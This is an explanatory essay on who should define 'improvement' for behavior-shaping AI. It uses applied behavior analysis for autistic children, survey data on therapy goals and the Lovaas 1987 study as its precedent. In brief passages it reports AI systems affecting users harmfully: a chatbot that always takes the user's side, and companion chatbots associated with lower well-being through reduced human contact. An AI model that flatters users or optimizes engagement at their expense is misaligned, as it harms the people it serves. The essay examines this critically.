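# Who decides what counts as improvement: setting objectives for behavior-changing AI, with autism therapy as the test case

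## Behavioral autism therapy and the problem of defining success

Behavior-shaping AI is artificial intelligence whose purpose or regular effect is to change what its users do or want. Examples include phone fitness coaches, therapy robots and companion chatbots. Every such system has an objective, a written or coded statement of what it should achieve, and developers train or judge the system against it. Whoever writes the objective decides what counts as improvement in the users' lives.

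Therapists who work with autistic children have been deciding what counts as improvement since the 1960s. Their best-known methods, together called applied behavior analysis (ABA), change observable behavior by controlling what comes before and after it, chiefly through rewards. For decades, many practitioners judged success by how typical a child came to look. Many autistic adults, including some who grew up with the therapy, reject that standard. Their dispute with the profession is a useful precedent for AI developers, who now face similar choices.

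### Autism and the range of support needs

Autism is a diverse group of conditions related to brain development. Autistic people have some difficulty with social interaction and communication, and many react unusually to sensations or find it hard to switch between activities. Some live independently, while others have severe disabilities and need lifelong care, according to the World Health Organization's *Autism* (2025).

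The CDC, the US public health agency, found autism in about 1 in 31 eight-year-olds at 16 monitoring sites in 2022. Nearly 40% of those with an IQ score on file had an intellectual disability, meaning a score of 70 or lower. Roughly 25–30% of autistic children remain minimally verbal past age five, according to *Exploring the clinical features of minimally verbal autistic children*.

Some researchers use the term "profound autism" for people with the greatest needs. Siegel, Lord and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a consensus research definition for profound autism*, surveyed clinicians, researchers, caregivers and autistic people, and 76% of final-round respondents accepted a definition. It covers autistic people aged eight or older who need adult supervision to stay safe, have daily living skills far below those expected for their age, and have an IQ below 50, very little speech, or both.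 Only two first-round respondents identified as autistic. By the CDC's simpler criteria, 26.7% of autistic eight-year-olds have profound autism, though estimates across studies range from 11% to 58%. *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism* reports self-injury in 36.5% of people with profound autism and 24.9% of other autistic people. The argument over therapy goals therefore has to cover both an adult who holds a job and would like to be left alone and a child who cannot speak and bangs his head against the wall.

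Autistic people disagree even about vocabulary. *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe* (Keating, Hickman and colleagues, 2022) found that 79.5% of 654 autistic adults were happy to use "autistic person" and 23.9% "person with autism". People who favor the first wording often regard autism as part of who they are and think the second implies that it should be removed. But *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?* (Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren, 2022) found that 68.3% of 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands preferred to put the person first.

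### How a teaching trial works

The basic unit of traditional ABA is the discrete trial, a short exchange between therapist and child with a fixed order of steps. De Matos, de Brito and colleagues taught six students in Brazil to run such trials with six autistic children aged five to nine (*Training University Psychology Students to Teach Multiple Skills to Children with Autism*, 2025).

Suppose the target is eye contact. The therapist gets the child's attention, gives an instruction such as "look at me", and waits a few seconds for a response. The therapist may also give extra help, called a prompt, such as a gesture or a demonstration. If the child responds correctly, the therapist immediately gives a reward, having found out beforehand what the child likes. In the Brazilian study, the reward was praise and a favorite game or toy. If the child makes a mistake or does nothing, the therapist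 shows the correct response. The therapist then records the result on a sheet, pauses briefly, and starts the next trial.

*Using Behavioral Skill Training to Extend Discrete-Trial Teaching Skills Across Instructional Programs* (Olaff, Koch and Brand, 2025) describes a seven-year-old boy in a Norwegian classroom who collected tokens during lessons and exchanged twelve of them for a pretend key to a treasure box of surprises. His teaching assistants practiced a rule for gradually reducing their help. After two correct answers in a row, they waited longer before prompting him, and after an error they returned to the shorter wait.

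In *Exploring the Acquisition of Social Communication Skills in Children with Autism*, parents ran 36 eye-contact trials a day, in blocks of nine. A child advanced to the next level after giving at least eight correct responses in each of three consecutive blocks.

Such a rule determines whether the child has met the target, but not whether the target was worth meeting. Someone chose the target before the first trial, and that choice set the objective. De Matos and colleagues drew their ten training skills from a manual of common goals for autistic learners. One was to hold eye contact for ten seconds on request. The students later taught from each child's individual program, and all six programs put sitting still and making eye contact at the top. One child gave 156 correct responses and one incorrect response in the eye-contact program, an almost perfect result by the program's own measure.

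Seconds of eye contact are an easily counted proxy for what the therapist really wants, which is social connection. *A Pilot Trial of a Manualized Psychoeducation Module for Parents of Children* justified eye-contact training by the importance of eye contact to social communication. Parents held the child's face while talking, the adults counted the seconds of eye contact, and a child who reached the first target, say five seconds, got a longer one. This procedure would not detect a child who had learned to stare but had made no friends. Baer and his co-authors, founders of ABA, conceded in a passage reproduced in Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis* that the field may have taught many social skills without examining whether they furthered anyone's social life.

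### From drills to play

Discrete trials became popular after a 1987 study by the psychologist Ivar Lovaas, who reported dramatic gains in nearly half of the children he treated intensively. The classic setting was a table with flashcards, and the rewards were snacks or stickers. *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* (Schreibman, Dawson and colleagues, 2015) reviews the drawbacks that researchers had found by the mid-to-late 1980s. Some children did not use their new skills outside the lesson, some came to depend on prompts or showed little spontaneity, and some behaved badly to escape the sessions.

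The play-based forms that followed are called naturalistic developmental behavioral interventions. The adult teaches during play and daily routines, shares control of the activity with the child, and uses rewards that follow naturally from what the child did. For example, a child who says "car" gets the car, whereas a drill might reward the same word with candy. Schreibman and colleagues cite evidence that children learn faster with the natural reward, but they count both forms as ABA and think drills are still the right choice for some skills and some children. Many practitioners combine the two.

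The newer methods mostly changed how adults teach and did not solve the problem of objectives. Schuck, Tagavi and colleagues (2021), a group of autistic and non-autistic authors sympathetic to play-based therapy, point out in *Neurodiversity and Autism Intervention* that its goals still often come from the behavior of non-autistic children, and that published trials still present a reduction in autism symptoms as a good result. A pleasant game can therefore serve the same end as a tedious drill. Discrete trials can also serve goals that few critics would object to, such as the reading, subtraction and making requests that the Brazilian children practiced.

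### Normalization and its critics

A normalization goal aims to make an autistic person look or act more like non-autistic people, whether or not the trait being changed does harm. Lovaas stated this goal openly when he described his most successful patients as "indistinguishable from their normal friends". The journalist Claudia Wallis recalled in Scientific American's *Autism Treatment Shifts Away from ‘Fixing’ the Condition* that therapists long used "optimal outcome" to mean that a child no longer met the criteria for the diagnosis.

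The therapy often targeted stimming, the repetitive movements or sounds, such as hand-flapping, that many autistic people use to calm or express themselves. Suppressing such habits to pass as non-autistic is called masking, which some studies associate with poor mental health. Masking makes it hard to judge therapy by outward behavior, because a child who has stopped feeling distress and a child who has learned to hide it can get the same score.

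Opposition to normalization goals comes largely from the neurodiversity movement, which treats autism and similar conditions as human variation to accept and support, not to cure. The movement grew out of autistic advocacy in the 1990s, when autistic people objected to the dominance of professionals and parent-run organizations. According to Schuck and colleagues, many in the movement support therapy when the therapist is respectful, the skills are useful, and the person's own sense of quality of life improves.

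### How an AI system gets its objective

Developers give AI systems objectives in several ways, and often combine them. The most literal is a coded reward, a number that a program calculates after each action. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries different actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes such an algorithm for a phone app that promotes physical activity. The algorithm learns when a prompt to move is likely to help, given circumstances such as the user's location and the time of day.

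The reward has to be something the phone can record, so it is usually a proxy measure. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025), which draws on work on an app to help people choose food with less sodium, warns other researchers against confusing the algorithm's reward with the behavior they want. In its example, a participant who has learned the habit may stop using the app because they no longer need it. A reward that tracked app use would count that person as a failure.

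Another source of objectives is human ratings, which chatbot developers rely on heavily. Raters pick the better of two answers. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. The objective is therefore whatever the raters tended to like. The raters may not resemble the users, and they judge an answer when they read it, without knowing what happens to a person who acts on it.

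Developers can also write a specification, a document in ordinary language describing how the system should behave, and use it to produce training examples or grade answers. A specification can express aims that no phone sensor could measure, but vague wording can obscure disagreement about those aims. For example, an instruction to support the user's well-being leaves open whose idea of well-being the system should apply.

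The comparison with autism therapy depends largely on chatbots doing more than supplying information. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that any AI system that advises, coaches or keeps people company works as a behavioral intervention on a large scale. Users interpret an answer through their existing beliefs and moods, give it more weight if it sounds fluent or authoritative, and use it in making decisions. The experience then affects how far they trust the next answer. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data, but the mechanism is plausible. A chatbot that always takes the user's side in a quarrel influences how the user thinks about quarrels, whether or not its developer intended this.

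*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through reduced contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the many dropouts, but a survey of this design cannot rule out other causes. If the companionship did lower well-being, a company that measured success in hours of conversation would have counted these users among its best results.

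### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In both ABA and behavior-shaping AI, someone other than the learner sets the target, a measurable proxy stands in for it, and repeated reinforcement moves behavior toward it. The well-being app in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) has all three features. Its AI coach rewards each interaction with badges and streaks, much as the Norwegian boy earned tokens. Its designers also want users to connect with other people, and a streak of conversations with the coach is at best indirect evidence of that. The two fields sometimes merge. In *Collaborative Research Project*, educators used a robot and the standard trial sequence to teach autistic children, and they rewarded responses that included touching the robot in turn.

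ABA rewards the child, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the algorithm, a difference that the shared word "reward" tends to obscure. The user changes only in response to what the algorithm then does. A therapist with a scoring sheet at least knows which behavior it scores, but an app's developers may never have written down the change they end up producing in people.

The circumstances of autism therapy also differ from those of most apps. Most ABA clients are children, and adults hold the legal power to consent for them. A child can give or withhold assent, meaning their own agreement to take part, shown in words or conduct, but an adult decides what to do about a refusal. An adult app user can simply delete the app. Therapists usually work face to face and can stop when a child is upset, while software responds only to the signs it was built to detect. Intensive ABA also takes far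 more time than most apps, at 25–40 hours a week for several years, although the Brazilian children attended for only 90 minutes a week. Findings about harm from autism therapy therefore do not apply directly to an adult using a fitness app. They are more relevant to AI for children, or for adults whose guardians decide for them. However, a developer's bad reward function can affect every user at once, while a therapist's bad target affects one caseload.

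### Three disputes and five possible judges

Behavior analysts use the term "social validity" for how far the people concerned judge a therapy's goals, procedures and results to be worthwhile and acceptable. *Social validity as an interactive process* (Agana, Sidener and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the behavior analyst Montrose Wolf, who urged colleagues to collect these opinions alongside their objective data. Wolf's division into goals, procedures and results is helpful because critics and defenders of ABA often argue about different things, one side about goals and the other about procedures.

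A dispute over goals is about whether to teach a behavior at all. Scientific American reported the case of a teenager who told his therapist that he no longer wanted to work on eye contact, an objection that gentler teaching would not have addressed.

In the 1960s and 1970s, some therapists used electric shocks and slaps, which almost the whole field has since abandoned. That reform addressed an objection to the methods, but therapists could still use praise and toys to pursue the same normalization goals.

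People who agree on goals and procedures can still disagree about how to measure results. A parent's rating of a play program may not show whether the child ever starts a game with another child. One established method compares the client with typical peers. For an autistic client, this comparison can reintroduce normalization as a goal, whatever the therapist wrote in the plan.

In all three disputes, the verdict depends on who gives it. *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions* notes that ratings in autism research usually come from parents or therapists. De Matos and colleagues instead asked the six students, who gave their own training top ratings. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, written by behavior analysts, accepts that published studies seldom include autistic people in choosing goals, but adds that everyday practice may differ.

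There are five main candidates for deciding what counts as improvement. Professionals have training and can compare many cases. Parents and guardians know the child and carry legal responsibility. Autistic people as a group can describe from experience what a therapy requires of someone. Each autistic individual has a special claim over his or her own life, including the right to disagree with the group. The fifth option is a shared process in which they all set the objective together and nobody is given the final word in advance.

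## Which therapy goals are disputed and which are shared

Who judges improvement matters most for goals on which the possible judges disagree. In several recent surveys, autistic adults, and in most cases parents or professionals too, rated therapy goals or practices. These groups seem to disagree about less than the public argument over ABA suggests. Large majorities in every group want therapy to keep a child safe and improve the child's life. The groups disagree mainly about goals that would make a child look less autistic.

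### How autistic adults rated 19 common goals

The most detailed ratings come from *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions*, a 2024 survey of 235 autistic adults, about two-thirds of them in the United States. The researchers, two of whom are autistic, asked respondents to rate their agreement with 19 common goals and 22 practices from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). They counted even slight agreement as an endorsement. A majority endorsed ten of the goals, but the published table omits one of the 19.

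| Goal | Endorsed by | Mean rating (1–6) | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing danger | 96% | 5.4 | Uncontroversial |
| Improving communication skills | 92% | 4.9 | Social |
| Improving quality of life | 91% | 5.3 | Uncontroversial |
| Reducing self-injury | 91% | 5.1 | Uncontroversial |
| Increasing independence | 88% | 4.7 | Uncontroversial |
| Toileting | 88% | 4.8 | Uncontroversial |
| Improving interpersonal skills | 80% | 4.5 | Social |
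| Learning rules of interaction | 69% | 4.0 | Social |
| Improving conversation ability | 64% | 3.9 | Social |
| Increasing school readiness | 49% | 3.3 | Social |
| Reducing inattention or hyperactivity | 49% | 3.3 | Controversial |
| Improving sensory tolerance | 37% | 2.7 | Controversial |
| Reducing picky eating | 32% | 2.7 | Controversial |
| Reducing noncompliance | 27% | 2.4 | Controversial |
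| Increasing eye contact | 20% | 2.0 | Controversial |
| Reducing vocal stimming | 19% | 2.0 | Controversial |
| Reducing motor stimming | 12% | 1.7 | Controversial |
| Reducing fixations | 9% | 1.7 | Controversial |

Many of the goals near the top would suit any child, autistic or not. Those at the bottom are mostly normalization goals, which many of the sample strongly opposed. More than half chose "strongly disagree" for reducing stimming, reducing fixations and increasing eye contact.

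The clusters in the last column are groups of goals that people tended to rate alike. To find them statistically, the researchers built a network with strong links between goals that the same people tended to like or dislike, then looked for densely linked groups. They found three and named them afterward. The name "Controversial" is slightly misleading, because a goal that 9% of respondents support is hardly controversial among them. These adults disagree with the people who set such goals. Respondents were almost evenly split on only two goals, school readiness and reducing inattention or hyperactivity, which each had 49% support.

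Even the least popular goals had some supporters. The researchers suggest this is because a person might want to tolerate an unavoidable sound that interferes with work, or to spend less time on an interest that leaves too little time for school. They would allow such a goal if the client wants it or if it would significantly improve the client's quality of life, but they would first ask whether a change in the surroundings, such as headphones, would solve the problem.

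Only 70 of the 235 respondents said they had received behavioral therapy as children, while 111 said they had not and 45 were unsure. A defender of ABA might object that most of these critics never had the therapy, so the researchers checked whether the 70 answered differently. People with therapy experience had an estimated 0.8 times the odds of endorsing a controversial goal, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.1, and 1.7 times the odds of endorsing an uncontroversial one, with a range of 0.7 to 4.3. These estimates are too imprecise to support the objection or to show that experience makes no difference.

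Gender was the only characteristic that clearly predicted any answers. The odds of endorsing an uncontroversial goal were about one-fifth as high for respondents who were nonbinary or of another gender as for men. At least 51 of the 235 respondents were nonbinary, so a sample with a different gender mix might produce somewhat different percentages.

### How general wording hides disagreement

In this survey, 92% of respondents endorsed "improving communication skills" as a goal. But only 13% agreed that therapists should promote communication by focusing primarily on speech, the lowest figure for any of the 22 practices. Almost all respondents (99%) agreed that therapists should use any technique that works, such as sign language, pointing to symbols or a speech-generating device.

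A therapist who drills a nonspeaking child in word sounds can write "improve communication" in the plan, and so can one who gives the child a tablet with picture symbols. Nearly all the respondents would approve of the phrase, but few would approve of the first therapist's program if speech were its main focus. The gentler, play-based methods have the same problem. *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions* cites an earlier study in which autistic adults watched clips of one such method being used to encourage children to speak. Many thought it unnecessary, and possibly harmful, to put speech ahead of other ways of communicating.

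Teaching safety can also overlap with teaching compliance. Reducing danger had 96% support and reducing noncompliance had 27%, but a therapist who teaches a child to stop at the curb when an adult shouts could describe the lesson as serving either goal.

Anyone writing a general objective should therefore be cautious about high approval figures. Survey respondents approve the wording of a goal, but a therapy program or AI system is built around whatever its designers decided to measure. Suppose a company builds a language app for autistic children with the objective "improve communication" and trains it to maximize the number of words a child speaks per session. The company could truthfully say that 92% of surveyed autistic adults support its objective, even though only 13% support the approach its measure implements. A better survey would describe the measure and ask about particular cases,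 such as whether a child has succeeded if they learned to ask for things with a tablet but said no new words.

Short survey items can also exaggerate disagreement. The questionnaire did not explain the reason for any goal or describe the child. The researchers acknowledge that school readiness might seem reasonable for an older child but not for a toddler, and that "support" might have provoked less opposition than "intervention", which sounds medical. In *A qualitative investigation into autistic adults’ perspectives on intervention goals*, Schuck, Geng and colleagues (much the same team) analyzed autistic adults' written comments on common goals. Between 120 and 189 people commented on each goal. One of the four themes was "Implementation Matters", so some people who rejected a goal may have been rejecting the way they expected a therapist to pursue it.

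### Where autistic adults, parents and professionals differ

In *Community perspectives on the appropriateness and importance of support goals*, Waddington, Minnell and colleagues (2023) asked 87 autistic adults, 159 parents and 80 professionals in New Zealand and Australia the same questions, so their answers show how far the groups disagree. Respondents imagined a three-year-old autistic child who was developmentally able to do something but usually did not. They said whether each goal was appropriate and, if so, rated its priority from 1 (high) to 4 (not at all a priority). The researchers averaged the ratings within each of ten domains. A lower average means a higher priority.

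| Domain | Autistic adults | Parents | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes by the adults around the child | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Reducing harmful behavior | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Quality of life | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| Communication | 2.03 | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| Daily living skills | 2.04 | 2.04 | 1.93 |
| Participation | 2.57 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| Motor skills | 2.36 | 2.23 | 2.27 |
| Academic skills | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.90 |
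| Play skills | 3.02 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Autism characteristics | 3.22 | 2.56 | 2.42 |

The three groups are never more than 0.17 points apart in the top three domains. All of them gave the highest priority to changing what the adults around the child do. An objective that covers only the child's behavior omits this shared priority.

The widest gap, 0.8 points, is between autistic adults and professionals over autism characteristics, a domain that includes eye contact, intense interests and repetitive behavior. In this domain, 72% of the autistic adults called at least one goal inappropriate, compared with 35% of parents and 36% of professionals. Parents and professionals also gave these goals low priority.

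Play is a less obvious source of disagreement. Among autistic adults, 47% considered at least one play goal inappropriate, compared with 22% of parents and 14% of professionals. For participation goals, the figures were 22%, 9% and 4%. Waddington and colleagues point out that many autistic adults reject the idea that there is one correct way to play, and may suspect that participation goals require a child to perform for others. Parents and professionals seem to know about the objections to eye-contact training, but may not realize that teaching pretend play can raise the same objections.

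The averages combine two different objections, because the researchers scored a goal 4 whether a respondent called it inappropriate or merely not a priority. Someone who thinks eye-contact training is wrong wants it removed from the list of goals, but a system that treated it as a low priority might still pursue it once the more important goals were met.

The three groups also overlap. Each person answered in one role, but 106 of the 326 respondents were autistic, and at least 19 of them answered as parents or professionals. Parents whose child also had global developmental delay (delays in several areas of development) gave higher priority to play and daily living skills than other parents did. Some of the disagreement between groups may therefore come from respondents thinking about different children.

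People who disagree about normalization can still agree about teaching practical skills. In *Community views of neurodiversity, models of disability and autism intervention*, Dwyer, Gurba and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people, 278 of them autistic. The team published two papers on these respondents, which count as one sample. Supporters of the neurodiversity movement were less favorable both to normalization and to teaching adaptive skills, the practical abilities of everyday life. But support for teaching adaptive skills was broad across the whole sample, including among people who hold a strong version of the social model of disability, in which society causes all of a disabled person's difficulties. People with this view also supported curing depression and epilepsy.

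*Whose Expertise Is It?* (Gillespie-Lynch, Kapp and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier survey in which autistic and non-autistic people attached similar importance to help with adaptive skills. In the paper's own survey of 636 adults, people who thought it more important to make autistic people appear normal also expressed more stigma toward them. This correlation does not show whether either attitude caused the other.

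Chazin, Ledford and colleagues (2024), in *Centering Autistic Perspectives*, surveyed 660 autistic adults, caregivers and early childhood practitioners. Respondents rated goals that promote self-determination highly and goals that promote masking poorly. Mathur, Tarbox and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Humility*, a dialogue between behavior analysts and scholars critical of the field, report that the overwhelming majority of the 226 autistic respondents said therapists should never work on increasing eye contact or reducing repetitive behavior, or should give these goals very low priority. These respondents strongly approved of teaching a child to say "stop" or "no", a skill that a program rewarding compliance at every step could work against. Mathur and colleagues add that some goals in the survey may suit learners with an intellectual disability better than other autistic learners,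 which makes the ratings harder to interpret.

*Community Priorities for Outcomes Targeted During Professional Supports for Autistic Children* (Sulek, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) also found that respondents favored outcomes concerned with the child's well-being and satisfaction. According to Simply Psychology's *Rethinking Support for Young Autistic Children*, a 2026 systematic review of 15 studies from eight countries found wide agreement on communication, emotional well-being and autonomy. Some professionals still favored conventional goals, possibly because schools require specific, observable behaviors before they will provide funding or a place. Studies from before 2020 dealt more with compliance and academic milestones, and later ones more with inclusion and quality of life. That could reflect a change in opinion or in what researchers chose to ask. The review may include some of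 the surveys described here, so it may not be fully independent evidence.

### Ratings of procedures and of ABA itself

Parents and autistic adults differ more when asked about ABA by name. *Building on Common Ground* (D'Agostino, Bhana-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 33 autistic adults and 37 parents of young autistic children, using a six-point scale of agreement. Parents averaged 5.05 on whether they would recommend ABA-based early intervention, and autistic adults averaged 3.67. Parents averaged 4.86 on whether they liked its procedures, compared with 3.48 for autistic adults. Autistic adults were also more worried about side effects, averaging 4.21 compared with 2.73 for parents.

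When the questions described specific practices without the label, most of the gap disappeared. Parents rated planning around the individual child 5.41 and autistic adults rated it 5.36. For natural rewards the child likes, the ratings were 5.22 and 5.06. The largest difference D'Agostino and colleagues describe for a practice was on letting the child lead, which autistic adults rated 5.12 and parents rated 4.35.

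The researchers left ABA undefined so that people would answer from their own experience. The two groups may therefore have had different therapies in mind, one that a young child receives now and one from years ago. The study also included only parents whose children had received ABA, which probably widened the gap by excluding families that had avoided it. With only 70 respondents, the averages are not very reliable, but the contrast between responses to the label and to the practices fits the wording effects in the larger survey.

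Autistic adults' views on rewards vary more than the debate sometimes implies. In *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions*, 62% endorsed natural rewards and 35% endorsed candy or stickers. Autistic adults surveyed by Chazin and colleagues disapproved of food rewards, token rewards, and punishment systems for whole classrooms. Respondents across that survey's groups preferred changes made before a problem arises and gave low ratings to some forms of extinction, in which adults withhold the reward that has kept a behavior going.

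Among the 235 autistic adults, 92% said therapists should focus on a child's thoughts and feelings, but only 30% said they should focus on external behavior. These answers are especially awkward for anyone designing a measure, because a therapist's scoring sheet and most of the sensors an app can use record external behavior.

When asked who should lead in choosing the goals, 95% of the same respondents endorsed children who can communicate their needs, 65% endorsed trained professionals and 62% endorsed parents. Respondents could endorse every option, and many apparently wanted a shared process. Almost all (96%) wanted therapists to consult autistic adults. Respondents rated goals chosen by children about two standard deviations higher than goals chosen by parents or professionals, which is a very large difference. Ratings for goals chosen by parents and by professionals were about the same.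 The groups surveyed by Chazin and colleagues also regarded the child as the most important party to the decision. These findings don't settle what to do when the child and the parents want different things.

### Who is missing from the surveys

All these surveys relied on volunteers, mostly recruited online, and people with strong opinions about therapy are more likely to volunteer. Of the 235 autistic adults, 82% were white, as were 32 of the 33 respondents in the survey by D'Agostino and colleagues. In that smaller survey, about 70% of the autistic adults had some education or training after high school.

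A less visible problem is that many of the autistic adults who judged these therapy goals were not diagnosed until adulthood. The average age at diagnosis was about 25 in the American-led survey of 19 goals and 27 among the autistic adults in New Zealand and Australia. The children now in intensive therapy were diagnosed in early childhood, often because their difficulties were obvious. The adults can describe how masking harms them, but most cannot say from experience what years of that therapy are like.

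The most serious gap is the near absence of people with the greatest support needs. In the 504-person sample, only five people did not speak and only seven had an intellectual disability. Even if all of them were among the 278 autistic respondents, less than 2% of that group would be non-speaking and less than 3% would have an intellectual disability, which is many times more common among autistic children. Survey design makes the gap worse. The study by D'Agostino and colleagues excluded autistic adults who could not answer without a support worker or relative dictating their responses.

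Including the people the surveys missed might not change the ratings at the top of the list. Probably no group would oppose reducing danger, and reducing self-injury is most relevant to the people who were missed. Their views on the middle of the list are much harder to guess. An adult who has never spoken might value speech training far more than the 13% figure suggests, or even less after years of unsuccessful drills.

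Children were also missing, although the respondents thought children's own wishes should count most. Researchers have developed interview and photography methods for autistic people who cannot complete an ordinary survey, and the 19-goal questionnaire study recommends using them with children currently in therapy. Without such research, the views of these children and of adults with the greatest needs reach the debate mainly through parents and guardians.

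## The case for professional standards

Someone has to choose goals for the children and adults whom the surveys missed, many of whom cannot explain what they want. Behavior analysts claim that role partly because of cases like the one that opens *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a defense of the field by behavior analysts, parents and autistic people. In the 1960s, Montrose Wolf and his colleagues treated a young autistic boy who risked losing his sight permanently unless he wore glasses, and who might have ended up in an institution. They rewarded small steps toward the behavior they wanted and withheld the rewards that had kept his tantrums going. Six months later, his mother reported that he still wore the glasses, no longer had tantrums and was talking more. Hardly anyone would object to the goal of saving his sight, and anyone could check whether he was wearing the glasses.

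### What trained judgment offers

Learning skills such as speaking, using the toilet, staying out of traffic and coping with a classroom often improves a child's life. Trained people can define these skills so precisely that two observers record the same thing. In the best-known study of ABA, observers who scored the same videotapes agreed completely on whether a child had said a recognizable word, whereas a parent longing for a first word may think they hear one before the child has said it.

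Professionals can also compare programs. Most children change over two years whatever their parents try, so a family cannot tell from one child whether a therapy worked. Families can then end up choosing a therapy because it is popular or offers hope. Lovaas (1987), in *Behavioral Treatment and Normal Educational and Intellectual Functioning in Young Autistic Children*, recalled that therapists in the Freudian tradition had long offered hope of recovery, until studies in the 1960s found that they could not deliver it. Facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand of a nonspeaking person at a keyboard, became popular later. Controlled tests showed that the helpers were producing the messages, usually without knowing it.

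In a 1968 passage that Athabasca University reproduces, the founders of ABA wrote that an application of their methods has failed if its effects are too small to have practical value.

Expertise also helps in deciding when a trait does harm. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* distinguishes a child malnourished from refusing food from a healthy child who is merely choosy. Therapists may have to begin treating the malnourished child with "escape extinction", in which refusing a bite no longer ends the meal, but may do better to avoid the technique with the choosy one. Most autistic adults in the 19-goal survey did not support reducing picky eating, but a respondent could have had either child in mind.

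A developer of behavior-shaping AI could make a similar argument for letting clinicians write the objective. Clinicians know which problems matter and which questionnaires detect them reliably, and they are less likely than a product team to settle for minutes of use as the measure of improvement.

The case for professional standards is weakest where it assumes that knowing how to change a behavior means knowing whether it should change. A behavior analyst is trained to count how often a boy flaps his hands, reduce the number, and find out whether he then plays more with toys. This training doesn't settle how to weigh the boy's comfort against the stares of strangers. The study that did most to establish the profession's authority involved judgments about both how to change behavior and whether to change it.

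### The 1987 study

Lovaas began the project at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1970. He believed that autistic children, unlike others, did not learn from their everyday surroundings. His team therefore tried to teach them for most of their waking hours, 365 days a year, and he hypothesized that some would catch up with their peers by first grade. All the children were under four at enrollment and had an independent diagnosis. He excluded the roughly 15% of referrals with the lowest developmental scores.

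The intensive group and the first control group each had nineteen children. Lovaas did not assign them at random, citing ethical concerns and protests from parents. The team checked staffing before contacting each family and placed the child in the intensive group unless the project was short of staff. Two children went to the control group because they lived more than an hour's drive away.

The intensive treatment was one-to-one teaching for at least two years. The paper gives the weekly hours as more than 40 in one passage and as an average of 40 in another. The first control group received the same kind of teaching for 10 hours a week or less, plus other services such as small special classes. The second control group was 21 similar children from another team's study, whom the project never treated.

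To meet the precise definition of "normal functioning", a child had to score in the normal range on a standard IQ test, complete first grade in an ordinary class, and be promoted to second grade by the teacher.

| Group | Weekly teaching by the project | Normal functioning | In a class for language delay | In a class for autistic or intellectually disabled children | Mean IQ at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
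| Intensive (19) | About 40 hours or more | 9 | 8 | 2 | 83.3 |
| First control (19) | 10 hours or less | 0 | 8 | 11 | 52.2 |
| Second control (21) | None | 1 | 10 | 10 | 57.5 |

Lovaas reported that 47% of children given intensive therapy reached normal functioning, against 2% of children in two control groups combined. Some later accounts misstate this comparison. Autism NOW's *Behavioral Treatment and Normal Educational and Intellectual Functioning in Autistic Children*, a short summary for the public, describes a control group that received no treatment, but the first control group received a smaller amount of the same therapy. No child in that group reached normal functioning, and the one control child who did had no contact with the project.

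Therapists also treated the groups differently. In the intensive group, they responded to aggression and stimming by ignoring them, using time-outs and teaching more acceptable behavior. As a last resort, they gave a loud "no" or a slap on the thigh. They did not use slaps systematically in the first control group because it had too few staff to teach alternative behavior as well.

Lovaas tested the punishments on eight children, four from each group. Without the "no" and the slap, the children's behavior improved only slightly and unsteadily. Once therapists introduced them, unwanted behavior, including stimming and noncompliance, dropped suddenly and stayed down. He concluded that nobody was likely to reproduce his results without the punishments. According to *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, two of whose authors worked with Lovaas, the project gave up spanking by the late 1970s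 and aimed for at least 100 rewards per punishment. If Lovaas was right, programs that have abandoned the punishments cannot assume they will match his results.

The obvious weakness in the design is how children were assigned to groups. Staff shortages probably had little to do with how severely a child was affected, and the groups scored alike at the start on nearly everything except age, with the control children about six months older when treatment began. But with nineteen children in each group, a test can easily miss a difference that matters. Lovaas also used a formula based on eight starting characteristics, which correctly identified all nine successful children and predicted that eight control children would have succeeded with intensive treatment. However, a formula with eight variables can often sort nineteen cases perfectly by luck, so this result offers limited reassurance.

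A separate problem with the school criterion is that a place in an ordinary first grade partly reflected how well adults had managed the child's reputation, even though school staff made the later placements themselves. The project used only preschools whose teachers helped with the treatment, and it occasionally withheld a child's diagnosis. If a child became known as autistic during the first year of preschool, the team encouraged starting over at another one.

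Schopler, Short and Mesibov accused Lovaas of overstating his results. Lovaas, Smith and McEachin replied in *Clarifying Comments on the Young Autism Study* (1989) that the control groups were unbiased and that the team had taken many measurements before treatment. A follow-up at an average age of 11.5 found that the intensive group had kept its advantage, according to the abstract in Autism Partnership's *General information*.

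IQ and school placement did not measure what the treatment was like for the child. Children in the intensive group who did not reach the standard kept receiving at least 40 hours a week for more than six years, over 14,000 hours each, and only one later reached it. Later trials and meta-analyses are better evidence of whether the therapy works, but the 1987 paper had a lasting influence on how people defined success.

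### How "indistinguishable" became an objective

Lovaas uses the phrase "indistinguishable from their normal friends" to report how school staff described the successful children, though readers often take it as a statement of his goal. He immediately concedes that closer testing might still find deficits. Mathur and colleagues write that the paper explicitly advocated indistinguishability as a goal, which is a stronger claim than the text supports.

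The follow-up study used the same word for test results, reporting that eight of the nine most successful children were indistinguishable from average children on tests of intelligence and adaptive behavior. In *The potential benefits of intensive behavioral intervention*, a page on treatment outcomes, the Lovaas Institute, itself a provider, then writes that some children "appear indistinguishable from their peers" on social and emotional measures. A remark by school staff had become a research finding and then a selling point. A therapist who wanted to deliver that result would have to work on whatever made a child stand out. AI developers risk a similar shift when they start training a system to raise a figure they once used to check it.

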